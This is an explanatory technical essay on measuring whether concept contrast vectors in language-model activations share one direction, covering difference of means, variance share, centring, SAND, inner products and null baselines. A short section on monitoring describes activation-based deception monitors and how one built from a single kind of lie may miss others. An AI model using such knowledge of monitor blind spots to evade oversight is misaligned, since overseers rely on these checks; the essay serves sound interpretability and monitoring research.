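# Measuring whether concept contrasts in model representations share a single direction

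## Contrasts, directions and the claim being tested

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. One of its most common methods for language models, which are programs that predict text piece by piece, is to compare two inputs that differ in one concept, such as a true statement and a false one. A researcher runs the model on each input, records the numbers inside the model, and subtracts one set from the other. The result is a vector, which has a direction. If many such pairs, built from different sentences, give roughly the same direction, that might suggest the model has "a direction for truth". Researchers can measure the agreement by finding the single line that best fits all the differences and computing how much of their total variance lies along it. A high or low value is harder to interpret, partly because "a single direction for X" can mean several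 things.

### Activations and contrast vectors

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), looks up a vector for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum of a token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back in. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Components called attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, so the last token of a sentence can carry information about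 the subject.

Because the stream is a sum, subtracting one prompt's stream from another's cancels the vectors they share. If the two prompts cause the earlier layers to add mostly the same vectors, the remainder reflects what differed.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) includes the prompts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Subtracting the final token's activation at some layer on the "He" prompt from its activation at the same layer on the "She" prompt gives a contrast vector. This vector should contain gender, but it will also contain anything else that differs between the two activations. For example, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender,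 in their first letter, and in rank in a pack of cards. Subtraction can't separate these differences with only one pair.

The usual remedy is to average. In an exercise from Northeastern's *Week 4* course notes, students collect 20 to 30 puns and as many ordinary sentences, record the residual stream at the final token of each, average the two groups separately and subtract one average from the other. The result is called the difference of means. Averaging tends to cancel random variation between sentences, but it preserves any systematic difference between the groups, including differences unrelated to the concept. If the puns happened to be shorter than the other sentences, the result would reflect length as well as humour. When the prompts come in matched pairs, the difference of means equals the average of the individual contrast vectors.

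### Cosines and principal components

Suppose a model held only two numbers for each token. The "He" prompt gives (1, 2), the "She" prompt gives (5, 3), and the contrast vector is (4, 1). Two more pairs give (3, 0) and (4, −1). Each contrast is an arrow from the origin, marked o, to a letter:

```
 1 |               A
   |
 0 o-----------B-----------  best-fitting line
   |
-1 |               C
   0   1   2   3   4
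```

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here A and C have a cosine of 0.88, and B has a cosine of 0.97 with each of them.

Principal component analysis finds the line along which a set of points spreads most, then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. If we apply it directly to the three arrows, the leading line is horizontal. But the standard procedure first subtracts the average of the points, here about (3.7, 0), which is what the arrows have in common. The remainder spreads mainly up and down, so the leading line becomes vertical.

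Both tools also depend on the scale of the axes. Park and colleagues show that training does not fix this scale at the last layer, because one can stretch the activation space and adjust the output weights to compensate without changing the model's predictions. Stretching the vertical axis in the picture fourfold reduces the cosine between A and C from 0.88 to 0. Park and colleagues respond by choosing a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the gender of its subject, lie at right angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue more generally that the idea of a feature as a direction requires no notion of angle, while the cosines and variance figures used to support it do. An ordinary cosine can still be useful, but it depends on the choice of geometry as well as the activations.

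### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and its best-known precursor is arithmetic on word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that, in vectors from an early neural language model, "apple" minus "apples" was close to "car" minus "cars". They tested this with 8,000 grammatical analogy questions. To complete "see is to saw as return is to ...", they added the difference between "saw" and "see" to "return" and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. With their largest vectors, they answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. Their example of king, man, woman and queen became the most famous.

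The modern wording, that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, dates from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They criticize how people use it. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples, since some models place the days of the week on a circle, while hardly anything could refute the weak form, that some features are directions. They want each claim to name the model, layer, feature and data, and to state whether it means that the information is present or that the model uses it.

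### Three claims

Park and colleagues distinguish three senses of "linear representation", and a researcher who refers to "a single direction for X" might mean any of them.

The geometric claim is that the contrasts are parallel. It concerns only the vectors being analyzed, and the variance share measures it directly.

The decoding claim is that one direction can be used to detect the concept in contexts not used to find it. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers can train the weights on labelled examples or use the difference of means. Success on new sentences of the same sort is weak evidence, since a probe can score well for the wrong reason. If the French text in a training set were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender.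 A probe can also memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to test how well the probe does when the words have random labels.

A probe's failure can also mislead, because the model may represent the same information under a different contrast. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%.

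A concept may also be readable from more than one direction. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for gender in BERT, an older language model. The directions found by logistic regression kept all the gender information that a linear classifier could extract from the full activations. Yet after those directions were removed, a classifier could still recover much of that information from the remainder. A second method found different directions that kept the information equally well.

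The causal claim is that acting on the direction changes behaviour in the way the concept predicts. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, so that an activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ has length one and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes the component along the direction, so that $h$ becomes $h - (h^\top d)\,d$. The length of a contrast vector affects steering if the vector is added without rescaling it to length one, but it makes no difference to ablation. Since any large push may disturb a model, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares its results with those of random directions scaled to the same length. The effect should also be specific to the concept. For example, a gender vector should turn "he" into "she" without also turning English into French.

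Park and colleagues prove something close to equivalence among the three claims. If the differences between output-word vectors for a concept are all parallel, their common direction is the right set of weights for reading the concept from the context. If the differences between context activations are all parallel, adding their common direction raises the probability of the target concept without changing that of unrelated concepts. The proofs assume that the paired contexts differ in the target concept and in nothing that can vary independently of it, which Park and colleagues admit is hard to arrange with actual prompts. As Lee and colleagues stress, the proofs also cover only the last layer, whereas the clearest directions in experiments tend to be in the middle of the network.

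There is also reason to expect probes and steering vectors to differ. Stretching an axis fourfold makes every contrast vector four times as large along that axis, but a probe's weight on that axis must shrink to a quarter to give the same scores. Yao and colleagues conclude that the two are different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length.

A concept's contrasts can all share one direction, and a probe can read the concept from it, even when changing the activation along that direction doesn't affect the output. In an invented example, a model has to continue "She is the monarch of England, and everyone admires" with "her" or "him". An early attention head copies the subject's gender to the last token, where it sets one number in the activation to +2 for women and −2 for men. At that token, every contrast between the female and male versions of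 a sentence is the same vector, with 4 in one place and 0 everywhere else, and a probe on that number gets every new sentence right. But neither the later layers nor the output step use this number, because a later head takes the gender directly from the word "She" or "He". The model therefore still produces "him" if we add 4 to the number in a "He" sentence, and setting the number to zero has no effect on any sentence.

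Real models also show a gap between detecting a concept and steering it, though rarely so cleanly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured a continuous family of directions, running from a probe that adjusts for correlations in the activations to the plain difference of means. With side effects held equal, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) confined probes to the directions with the most influence on later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with the probe improved by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, two families of open models. Evidently, some of what the ordinary probes relied on predicted the concept but had almost no effect on later computation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe down into simpler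 features and found that the features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones the model uses. I think these results make parallel contrasts a reason to run a steering experiment, but a poor substitute for its results.

### Pairs of prompts and averaged concepts

Papers that report how well contrasts agree compare different kinds of contrast. Some take one vector from each pair of prompts, so a hundred pairs about honesty give a hundred contrasts. Comparing these tests whether a concept looks the same from sentence to sentence. Others average over many prompts first and compare the averages, for instance one vector for each of several emotions. This usually tests whether different concepts, or different datasets for one concept, share an axis.

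Cosines between individual pair contrasts are not comparable with cosines between averaged contrasts. Suppose every pair contrast consists of a shared part of length 1 and a remainder of length 3 specific to its sentence, and all these parts are orthogonal (in a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors nearly are). Two such contrasts have a cosine of 1/10. Averaging 100 of them leaves the shared part at length 1 but shrinks the remainder to 0.3. Two averages made from separate sets of 100 pairs therefore have a cosine of 1/1.09, or about 0.92, and this increase comes entirely from averaging, not from any change in the model. Every pair contrast also has the same positive component along the shared part, so someone who knew that direction could tell which prompt was which in every pair without error. Weak agreement between individual pairs therefore does not rule out good decoding.

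### Monitoring and steering

Much of the interest in the question is practical. A monitor may compare a model's activations with a stored direction for, say, deception, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. This relies on a demanding form of the decoding claim, because the contexts that matter most may differ from those used to find the direction. If different contrasts for deception give different directions, a monitor built from one kind of lie may miss another. Steering methods rely on the causal claim, and often take their vector from a probe. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, the largest group of papers uses the linear representation hypothesis as a premise for methods like these.

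The premise can fail partially. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports on language model failures in medicine that could be read from the activations but were not corrected by adding a fixed vector. Erasing the direction still reduced performance by 3.6 percentage points, an effect specific to that direction. This suggests that the model was using something along the direction, even though the researchers could not control it by adding a fixed vector.

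## How a common direction and its variance share are computed

A single matrix decomposition of a set of contrast vectors gives a common direction, which researchers can use in later experiments, and a number for how closely the contrasts agree on it. The number also depends on whether researchers first rescale the contrasts or subtract their average, and on the geometry they choose for the space. Subtracting the average is a common default, but it can remove the concept altogether.

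### From a stack of contrasts to a share

Suppose there are $k$ contrast vectors, each with $d$ numbers. The procedure has four steps.

1. Divide each contrast by its own length, which gives unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$.
2. Stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns.
3. Take the singular value decomposition $X = USV^\top$, without first subtracting the average row.
4. Read off the first column of $V$ as the common direction $v$, and divide the largest squared singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values.

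This is principal component analysis applied directly to the contrasts. They have their largest total squared projection on the leading line, and that total is the largest squared singular value:

$$s_1^2 = \max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i^\top v)^2$$

Because every $u_i$ has length one, the squared singular values add up to $k$, so the variance share is $s_1^2/k$. This is the average squared cosine between the contrasts and the common direction. A share of 61% therefore means that a typical cosine with the common direction is about 0.78 in magnitude, not that 61% of the contrasts lie along it.

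The share depends only on the cosines between the contrasts. Let $C = XX^\top$ be the $k$ by $k$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the cosine between $u_i$ and $u_j$, with ones on the diagonal. Substituting the decomposition gives $C = U(SS^\top)U^\top$, so the eigenvalues of $C$ are the squared singular values of $X$ (plus some zeros if $k$ is larger than $d$). Writing $\lambda_1$ for the largest eigenvalue,

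$$\text{share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{k}$$

A reader can therefore recompute the share from a published table of cosines without access to the model. The share is at least $1/k$, because the $k$ eigenvalues add up to $k$ and so the largest is at least 1.

The simplest case is one in which every pair of contrasts has the same cosine $c$, with $c$ at least 0. Each row of $C$ then adds up to $1+(k-1)c$, so multiplying $C$ by a column of ones returns that column times $1+(k-1)c$. This makes $1+(k-1)c$ an eigenvalue. Any column whose entries add up to zero is also an eigenvector, with the smaller eigenvalue $1-c$. The share is therefore

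$$\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k} = c + \frac{1-c}{k}$$

The second form separates the agreement between contrasts from a part that shrinks as more contrasts are added. With a cosine of 0.1, three contrasts give a share of 40% and a hundred give 11%, so shares from sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Noise and shared baselines also affect the share to expect when the contrasts have no concept in common.

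### A common line or a common orientation

A simpler way to combine the contrasts is to average the unit vectors. Call the average $a$. Its squared length is the sum of all the entries of $C$ divided by $k^2$. There are $k$ ones on the diagonal and $k(k-1)$ other entries, whose average is the mean pairwise cosine $m$, so

$$\|a\|^2 = \frac{k + k(k-1)m}{k^2} = \frac{1+(k-1)m}{k}$$

This is the equal-cosine formula with $m$ in place of $c$. The share is never lower than this value. The projections of the contrasts onto the direction of $a$ average $\|a\|$, and the mean of squares is never below the square of the mean, so the mean squared projection is at least $\|a\|^2$. The share is the largest mean squared projection over all directions, so it is also at least $\|a\|^2$. It equals $\|a\|^2$ when the direction of $a$ has the same cosine with every contrast and no other direction gives a larger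 mean squared projection.

As an invented example, take three contrasts for honesty, each calculated as honest minus dishonest. One comes from trivia answers, one from personal stories and one from sales pitches. The trivia contrast has a cosine of 0.6 with the stories contrast and 0.5 with the sales contrast, while stories and sales have a cosine of only 0.1:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.5 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

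The eigenvalues are 1.83, 0.90 and 0.27, so the share is 1.83/3, or 61%. The mean pairwise cosine is 0.4, and the squared length of the average is (1 + 2 × 0.4)/3 = 0.60. The average and the leading component point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.998.

If the trivia contrast were reversed, its cosines with the others would be −0.6 and −0.5, the mean pairwise cosine would fall to −0.33, and the squared length of the average would fall to 0.11, but the share would stay at 61%. Reversing a contrast changes the sign of one row and one column of $C$, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and the square of the contrast's projection on any line also stays the same. The share therefore measures how closely the contrasts lie along a common line, regardless of which way each one points along it.

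This could matter a great deal for honesty, because a monitor that applies one direction and one threshold to all three kinds of text would classify honest trivia answers as lies. But some comparisons have no natural orientation. If a researcher asks whether hot against cold shares an axis with loud against quiet, the choice to pair "loud" with "hot" or with "cold" is arbitrary. That choice would affect the average but not the variance share.

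The same distinction arose in geology. Mardia (2024), in *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds*, describes how R. A. Fisher came to study the magnetism of Icelandic lavas in the early 1950s. Some lavas were magnetized along the Earth's present magnetic field and others in the opposite direction. In one group of 45 measurements, the average direction was within 3.9 degrees of the reverse of the present field, which supported the idea that the field had once flipped. A variance share calculated from those rocks would have been the same whether or not the field had flipped. Directional statistics, the discipline that grew out of Fisher's paper, has separate models for directions and for "axes", which are lines without a head or tail. Statisticians in this area call $\|a\|$ the mean resultant length.

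The sign of the leading component is arbitrary because if $v$ solves the maximization, so does $-v$. Which one the software returns depends on the implementation, so a researcher who wants to steer with the component must choose a sign. One option is the sign that gives $v$ a positive cosine with the average contrast. If the average is close to zero, this choice means little, and the researcher needs labelled examples to determine which sign corresponds to the concept.

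### Long contrasts

The first step, scaling to unit length, is easy to leave out, but without it one long contrast can inflate the share. Suppose four contrasts are at right angles to each other and one is three times as long as the rest. Without scaling, their squared lengths are 9, 1, 1 and 1, and the leading component points along the long contrast. The share is 9/12, or 75%, although no two contrasts share a direction. With scaling, the share is 25%, the lowest possible for four contrasts.

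A contrast can be long because the concept differs strongly between the two prompts or because the prompts differ in many other ways. Scaling all contrasts to the same length keeps the long ones from dominating, but it can also amplify unrelated differences. When the concept barely changes between two prompts, the contrast may be short and consist mostly of such differences, and scaling gives it as much influence as a clear case. If the scaled and unscaled shares differ widely, the lengths of the contrasts are probably worth examining.

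Methods differ in whether they scale the differences before the decomposition. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) do so in *Representation Engineering*, which popularised using vectors of this kind to read and control a model's concepts. In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, vgel introduces repeng, a software library based on that work, and describes a recipe without scaling. The recipe subtracts the activations for each pair of prompts, then runs a principal component analysis (PCA) that keeps one component.

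### Subtracting the average contrast

PCA normally begins by centring the data, which affects the result more than scaling does. Centring is sensible for ordinary data points, whose distance from the origin may mean nothing. Contrasts are already differences, so the origin represents no change between the two prompts, and the average contrast, which centring subtracts, may be the concept itself.

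Centring reduces the sum of the unit contrasts' squared lengths from $k$ to $k(1-\|a\|^2)$, where $a$ is their average. It therefore removes a fraction $\|a\|^2$ of the total, and this fraction is larger when the contrasts agree more closely. If every pair of contrasts has the same cosine $c$, the remainder spreads evenly over $k-1$ dimensions, so the centred share is $1/(k-1)$ for any $c$ below 1. For example, ten contrasts with cosines of 0.9 have an uncentred share of 91% and ten with cosines of 0.1 have one of 19%, but both sets have a centred share of 11%.

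In the honesty example, centring gives a misleading result in the other direction:

| Order of subtraction | Uncentred share | Squared length of average | Centred share | Cosine between centred and uncentred lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest minus dishonest in all three | 61% | 0.60 | 75% | 0.09 |
| Trivia contrast reversed | 61% | 0.11 | 66% | 0.997 |

When all three contrasts are in the same order, the centred share is higher than the uncentred share, but it belongs to a different line, nearly at right angles to the common direction. This line has a cosine of 0.67 with the stories contrast and −0.67 with the sales contrast, so it mainly describes how those two differ. When the trivia contrast is reversed, the average is short, so centring removes little and the centred line is almost identical to the uncentred one.

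bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, reports meeting the first situation in practice. The aim was to build a vector for a single concept by keeping the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and pairing it with many different baseline words. Each contrast is then the same ocean activation minus a different baseline activation. The average contrast is the ocean activation minus the average baseline, which is the vector bamdad wanted. Centring subtracts exactly that, and only the variation among the baseline words remains. The direction from repeng accordingly had an absolute cosine of 1.000, at every layer, with the top principal component of the baseline activations alone. Directions from two halves of the data had cosines of only about 0.1 to 0.4 with each other, compared with about 0.98 for the difference of means. This is one blog post about one dataset, but the cosine of 1.000 follows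 from the algebra and would appear with any model.

The report covers only a fixed positive prompt, and bamdad makes no claim about repeng's normal use, in which both prompts vary. For that use, vgel's examples suggest that centred PCA can produce working steering vectors. In one example, vgel prompted a model to pretend to be an honest or an untruthful person and continue about 300 simple facts, each cut off at many different points. With the resulting vector subtracted, the model explained being late for work by claiming that the sky was green.

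A likely explanation is that the strength of the concept varied between pairs. If contrast $i$ is $s_i\delta$ plus noise, where $\delta$ is the concept direction and $s_i$ is its strength in that pair, centring leaves $(s_i - \bar{s})\delta$ plus noise, where $\bar{s}$ is the average strength. The leading component can still lie along $\delta$, provided the strengths vary enough to stand out from the noise. A persona instruction, for example, might well have more effect at some points in a sentence than at others. But if the concept had the same strength in every pair, centring would remove it and leave only noise.

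### Why randomising the order helps

The procedure of Zou and colleagues also uses PCA but largely avoids the problem by varying the order of subtraction. They distinguish concepts, such as truthfulness, from functions, such as acting honestly. For a concept, they show the model unlabelled texts, ask it to consider how much of the concept each contains, pair the texts at random and subtract one activation in each pair from the other. Because the pairs are unsorted, the text with more of the concept comes first about half the time. For a function, the order is known because one prompt asks for the behaviour and the other doesn't. They multiply these differences by $(-1)^i$, which reverses the sign of every other one.

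Either way, contrasts in opposite orders nearly cancel in the average, so centring removes little. If the signs are independent and random, the cosines between different contrasts have an expected value of zero. Only the $k$ diagonal entries of $C$ then contribute to the expected squared length of the average, which is $k/k^2 = 1/k$. Zou and colleagues generally use between 5 and 128 pairs, so centring would remove about a fifth of the total with 5 pairs and less than 1% with 128. The uncentred share doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on signs. Centring each pair at its own midpoint, as some work on gender in word vectors does, has a similar effect, because every difference then enters once in each order.

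If half the texts are true and half are false, however, about half of the random pairs join two texts with the same label, and their differences add variation without a true/false contrast. Zou and colleagues report that larger differences in the concept within pairs tend to give more consistent results, although random pairs often suffice. Their method finds the direction without labels, but it does not determine which end means "true". To use the direction as a truth detector, they therefore choose its sign afterwards by comparing the scores with labels. In one experiment on a benchmark of common misconceptions, they used 25 labelled questions from a different benchmark to choose both the sign and the best layer.

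Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compare centred PCA with the difference of means for telling correct programs from incorrect ones. They say that PCA isolates correctness if correctness causes most of the variation between paired programs, but loses it if length or formatting causes more. The difference of means, they say, always keeps correctness but mixes it with anything else that systematically differs between the two groups. Their account of PCA is fair for uncentred or randomly ordered contrasts. If every difference runs from incorrect to correct, however, centring subtracts the average difference, which could remove correctness even if it dominates every contrast.

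Centring is useful for studying how contrasts differ from each other. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, centre their contrasts so that the components describe covariance and not the average offset. To study how kinds of refusal differ and overlap, they also remove the components most strongly related to the model's decision to refuse or comply. Some centred components still tracked this decision, which fits the idea that a concept can remain after centring when its strength varies between pairs. Shares from such an analysis exclude the average offset, so they don't measure the same thing as uncentred shares.

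### The average, the leading component and SAND

Three common estimates of a concept direction are all weighted sums of the same contrasts. For matched pairs, the difference of means adds up the raw contrasts, so each contributes in proportion to its length. The average unit contrast gives each the same influence. The leading component is

$$v = \frac{1}{s_1} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i u_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ come from the top eigenvector of $C$. They are larger for contrasts that agree better with the rest, and some can be negative. In the honesty example with its original order, they are 0.68 for trivia, 0.55 for stories and 0.48 for sales. If the trivia contrast is reversed, its weight becomes −0.68 and the direction does not move. The average does move, and its cosine with the leading component falls from 0.998 to 0.47.

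Nguyen and Leng give a statistical justification for averaging the unit contrasts. They assume the unit contrasts are random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly the equivalent of a normal distribution on a sphere. Its density at a unit vector $x$ is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\mu^\top x)$, where $\mu$ is the central direction and $\kappa$ measures how tightly the draws cluster around it. The product of the densities of all $k$ contrasts depends on $\mu$ only through $\mu^\top(u_1 + \dots + u_k)$, which is largest when $\mu$ points along the sum. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the direction is therefore the sum of the unit contrasts, rescaled to length one. Nguyen and Leng call the method SAND, for "Sum of Activation-base Normalized Difference". In ordinary geometry, it gives the direction of the average unit contrast, which is also the direction of the difference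 of means if all the raw contrasts have the same length.

Mardia explains that, under the same model, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\kappa$ depends on the data only through $\|a\|$, the length of the average. The estimate also depends on the number of dimensions. An average length of 0.5 gives a $\kappa$ of about 1.8 in three dimensions and about 2,700 in 4,096, so the length is easier to compare between models.

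The leading component has a similar justification under the Bingham distribution, which is a model for axes. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-x^\top A x)$ for some symmetric matrix $A$, so it is the same at $x$ and $-x$. The likelihood depends on the contrasts only through $X^\top X$, and the most likely central axis is the leading component. The choice between the average and the leading component therefore depends partly on whether the sign of each contrast carries information. The sign does carry information in contrasts such as honest minus dishonest, and only the average uses it.

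Neither model describes activations very well. The von Mises–Fisher distribution assumes that contrasts scatter evenly in every direction around the centre, but differences in topic or length between prompts would probably spread them along a few directions. This can distort the leading component more than it distorts the average, because the leading component follows the largest source of variation, whether or not that source is the concept.

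EleutherAI, a research organisation, gives a reason to prefer the difference of means for causal work. Neutralising the direction between the two class means is necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear classifier could learn about a two-valued concept. If the leading component points in a different direction, removing it will leave some of that information behind.

Choosing between the average and the first principal component often makes little difference. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, compared the two for the token activations of a sentence in BERT and other older models. In the last layer, their mean absolute cosine was above 0.99. The paper centred each activation by subtracting the mean of its own entries, not the mean activation across tokens, which would have made the average zero. It explains the result with the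 argument given earlier for equal cosines. If all the off-diagonal entries are about the same positive number, the top eigenvector has equal weights, so the leading component coincides with the average.

Two of their results are reasons not to read much into this match. It was equally close in the last few layers of models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. It also doesn't require a high share. Their estimates for BERT imply a typical cosine of about 0.39 between two tokens, which would give a share of about 41% for a 25-token sentence. When Wang and colleagues simulated vectors with no common average, the match disappeared, and the mean cosine was 0.16.

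A leading component can also be unstable. If the two largest singular values are close, small changes in the data can rotate it a long way, and if they are equal, many directions fit equally well. Some software uses a randomised approximation, which can make this worse. bamdad found that repeng used one without fixing the random seed, so identical inputs gave different vectors. The difference was hard to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. An exact decomposition removes this variation, but the result is still sensitive to which prompts are in the dataset.

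### Counting further components

The variance share describes only the first component. Researchers often describe the rest with an "effective rank", which is roughly the number of dimensions the contrasts occupy. They calculate it in more than one way.

The threshold version counts how many components it takes to reach a chosen fraction of the total. In the honesty example the components have shares of 61%, 30% and 9%. Two of them pass a threshold of 90%, but a threshold of 95% requires all three. The participation ratio avoids the threshold by combining all the eigenvalues:

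$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)q}$$

Here $q$ is the average squared cosine over all pairs of contrasts. The second form holds for unit contrasts, because the squared eigenvalues of $C$ have the same sum as its squared entries. The ratio is 1 when all the contrasts lie on one line and $k$ when they are all at right angles. For the honesty example it is 9/4.24, or about 2.1. Reversing a contrast does not change the ratio, because the ratio uses squared cosines.

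The two versions can give very different results. Ten contrasts with cosines of 0.5 between every pair have a share of 55%, and each of the other nine components has 5%. The participation ratio is 3.1, but reaching 90% takes eight components. A single shared direction plus a part specific to each contrast produces exactly these numbers, so it would be wrong to conclude that the concept has eight dimensions, or even three. If five of the ten contrasts instead lie on one line and five on another at right angles to it, there really are two shared directions. The share is then 50%, close to the first set's 55%, but the participation ratio and the number of components needed for 90% are both 2. The full list of eigenvalues distinguishes these sets much better than any single summary.

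### The choice of inner product

All these quantities depend on cosines, and a cosine depends on an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary rule multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A more general rule puts a symmetric, positive definite matrix $M$ between the vectors:

$$\cos_M(x, y) = \frac{x^\top M y}{\sqrt{x^\top M x}\,\sqrt{y^\top M y}}$$

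This gives the same result as multiplying every vector by $M^{1/2}$ and taking the ordinary cosine. The choice of $M$ therefore determines how the space is stretched, which affects both the cosines and the variance share.

The contrasts (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles and have a variance share of 50%. Stretching the first axis by a factor of three gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8 and a share of 90% along the first axis. Shrinking the first axis to a third of its original length instead gives a cosine of −0.8. The share is again 90%, but along the second axis, where the contrasts point in opposite directions.

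Park and colleagues propose a matrix based on $\Sigma$, the covariance over the vocabulary of the output-word vectors that the model uses to turn its last activation into predictions. Their causal inner product places $\Sigma^{-1}$ between two output-word vectors, which amounts to multiplying each by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This whitens the vectors, giving them the same variance in every direction. As Nguyen and Leng summarise the theory, multiplying activations by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ puts them in the same space as the whitened output-word vectors. The matrix $M$ for contrasts between activations is therefore $\Sigma$, and using $\Sigma^{-1}$ by mistake would stretch the directions that $\Sigma$ shrinks. The choice of matrix affects every cosine in a variance share, but in SAND it affects only the weight each contrast receives, because Nguyen and Leng map the result back to the original space.

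In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) estimated versions of $\Sigma$ for 17 models. In Gemma 2, the largest eigenvalue was about 160,000 times the smallest, so multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ or its inverse can change the relative length of two directions by a factor of 400. They also found that contrasts between activations lie mostly in directions where the output-word vectors vary little. They ranked the directions from most to least variance and added up each contrast's squared length along them. Random vectors reached half their squared length, on average, once the directions covered 76% of the variance, but concept contrasts needed 93%. The cosines would depend mainly on the small part of each contrast in high-variance directions if $M = \Sigma$, and on the part in low-variance directions if $M = \Sigma^{-1}$.

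Acharya and colleagues also tested whether the specific directions of $\Sigma$ are useful. They whitened activations in two languages, aligned the two spaces by a rotation and used the result to map concept vectors from one language to the other. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening beat plain alignment 50.3% of the time, and replacing $\Sigma$ with matrices that had the same eigenvalues but random directions beat it 51.0% of the time. This is evidence against a special role for the directions of $\Sigma$ in that task. It is weaker evidence against Park and colleagues' geometry, because the whitening applied $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ to activations, while the theory calls for $\Sigma^{1/2}$. The same control would work for a variance share. If random matrices with the same eigenvalues raise the share as much as $\Sigma$ does, the increase comes from the uneven stretching and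 is not evidence of causal structure.

Whitening with a matrix estimated from the contrasts themselves makes all their nonzero singular values equal, which erases the differences that the share is meant to measure. The matrix has to come from other data, such as the vocabulary or activations on unrelated text. Exactly parallel contrasts stay parallel under any invertible linear transformation, so a share of 100% holds under every inner product, but any lower share depends on the inner product used.

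## What variance share to expect without a common concept

A variance share of 50% is the lowest possible value for two contrasts. For ten contrasts with separate baselines, it would usually be good evidence of a common direction, but if all ten subtract the same baseline, it is slightly less than unrelated concepts would give. Interpreting a share therefore requires knowing both the floor, which is the lowest share that the number and construction of the contrasts allow, and the null value, which is the share to expect when the contrasts have no concept in common.

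Many measures of similarity between whole networks are also positive for unrelated representations, by an amount that depends on the number of samples and the width of the models. Earlier work had reported that image models and language models represent things more similarly as they grow. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this baseline in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare representations as a whole, although the models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours.

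### Orthogonal and random contrasts

For $k$ separate contrasts, the variance share is at least $1/k$, as derived earlier, or 10% for ten contrasts. It equals this minimum when the contrasts are all at right angles to each other.

Random vectors are only approximately at right angles, and the leading component takes advantage of whatever small cosines they have. For vectors spread evenly over all directions in $d$ dimensions, random matrix theory gives the approximation

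$$\text{null value} \approx \frac{\left(1+\sqrt{k/d}\right)^2}{k}$$

For ten contrasts, the null value is about 14% in 300 dimensions, a common size for word vectors, and about 11% in 4,096, a common size for the activations of language models. The formula is a limit for large $k$ and $d$, so it is somewhat too high for small sets, an error that a short simulation avoids. For example, two contrasts with cosine $c$ have a share of $(1+|c|)/2$, which averages 52% for random vectors in 300 dimensions, while the formula gives 58%.

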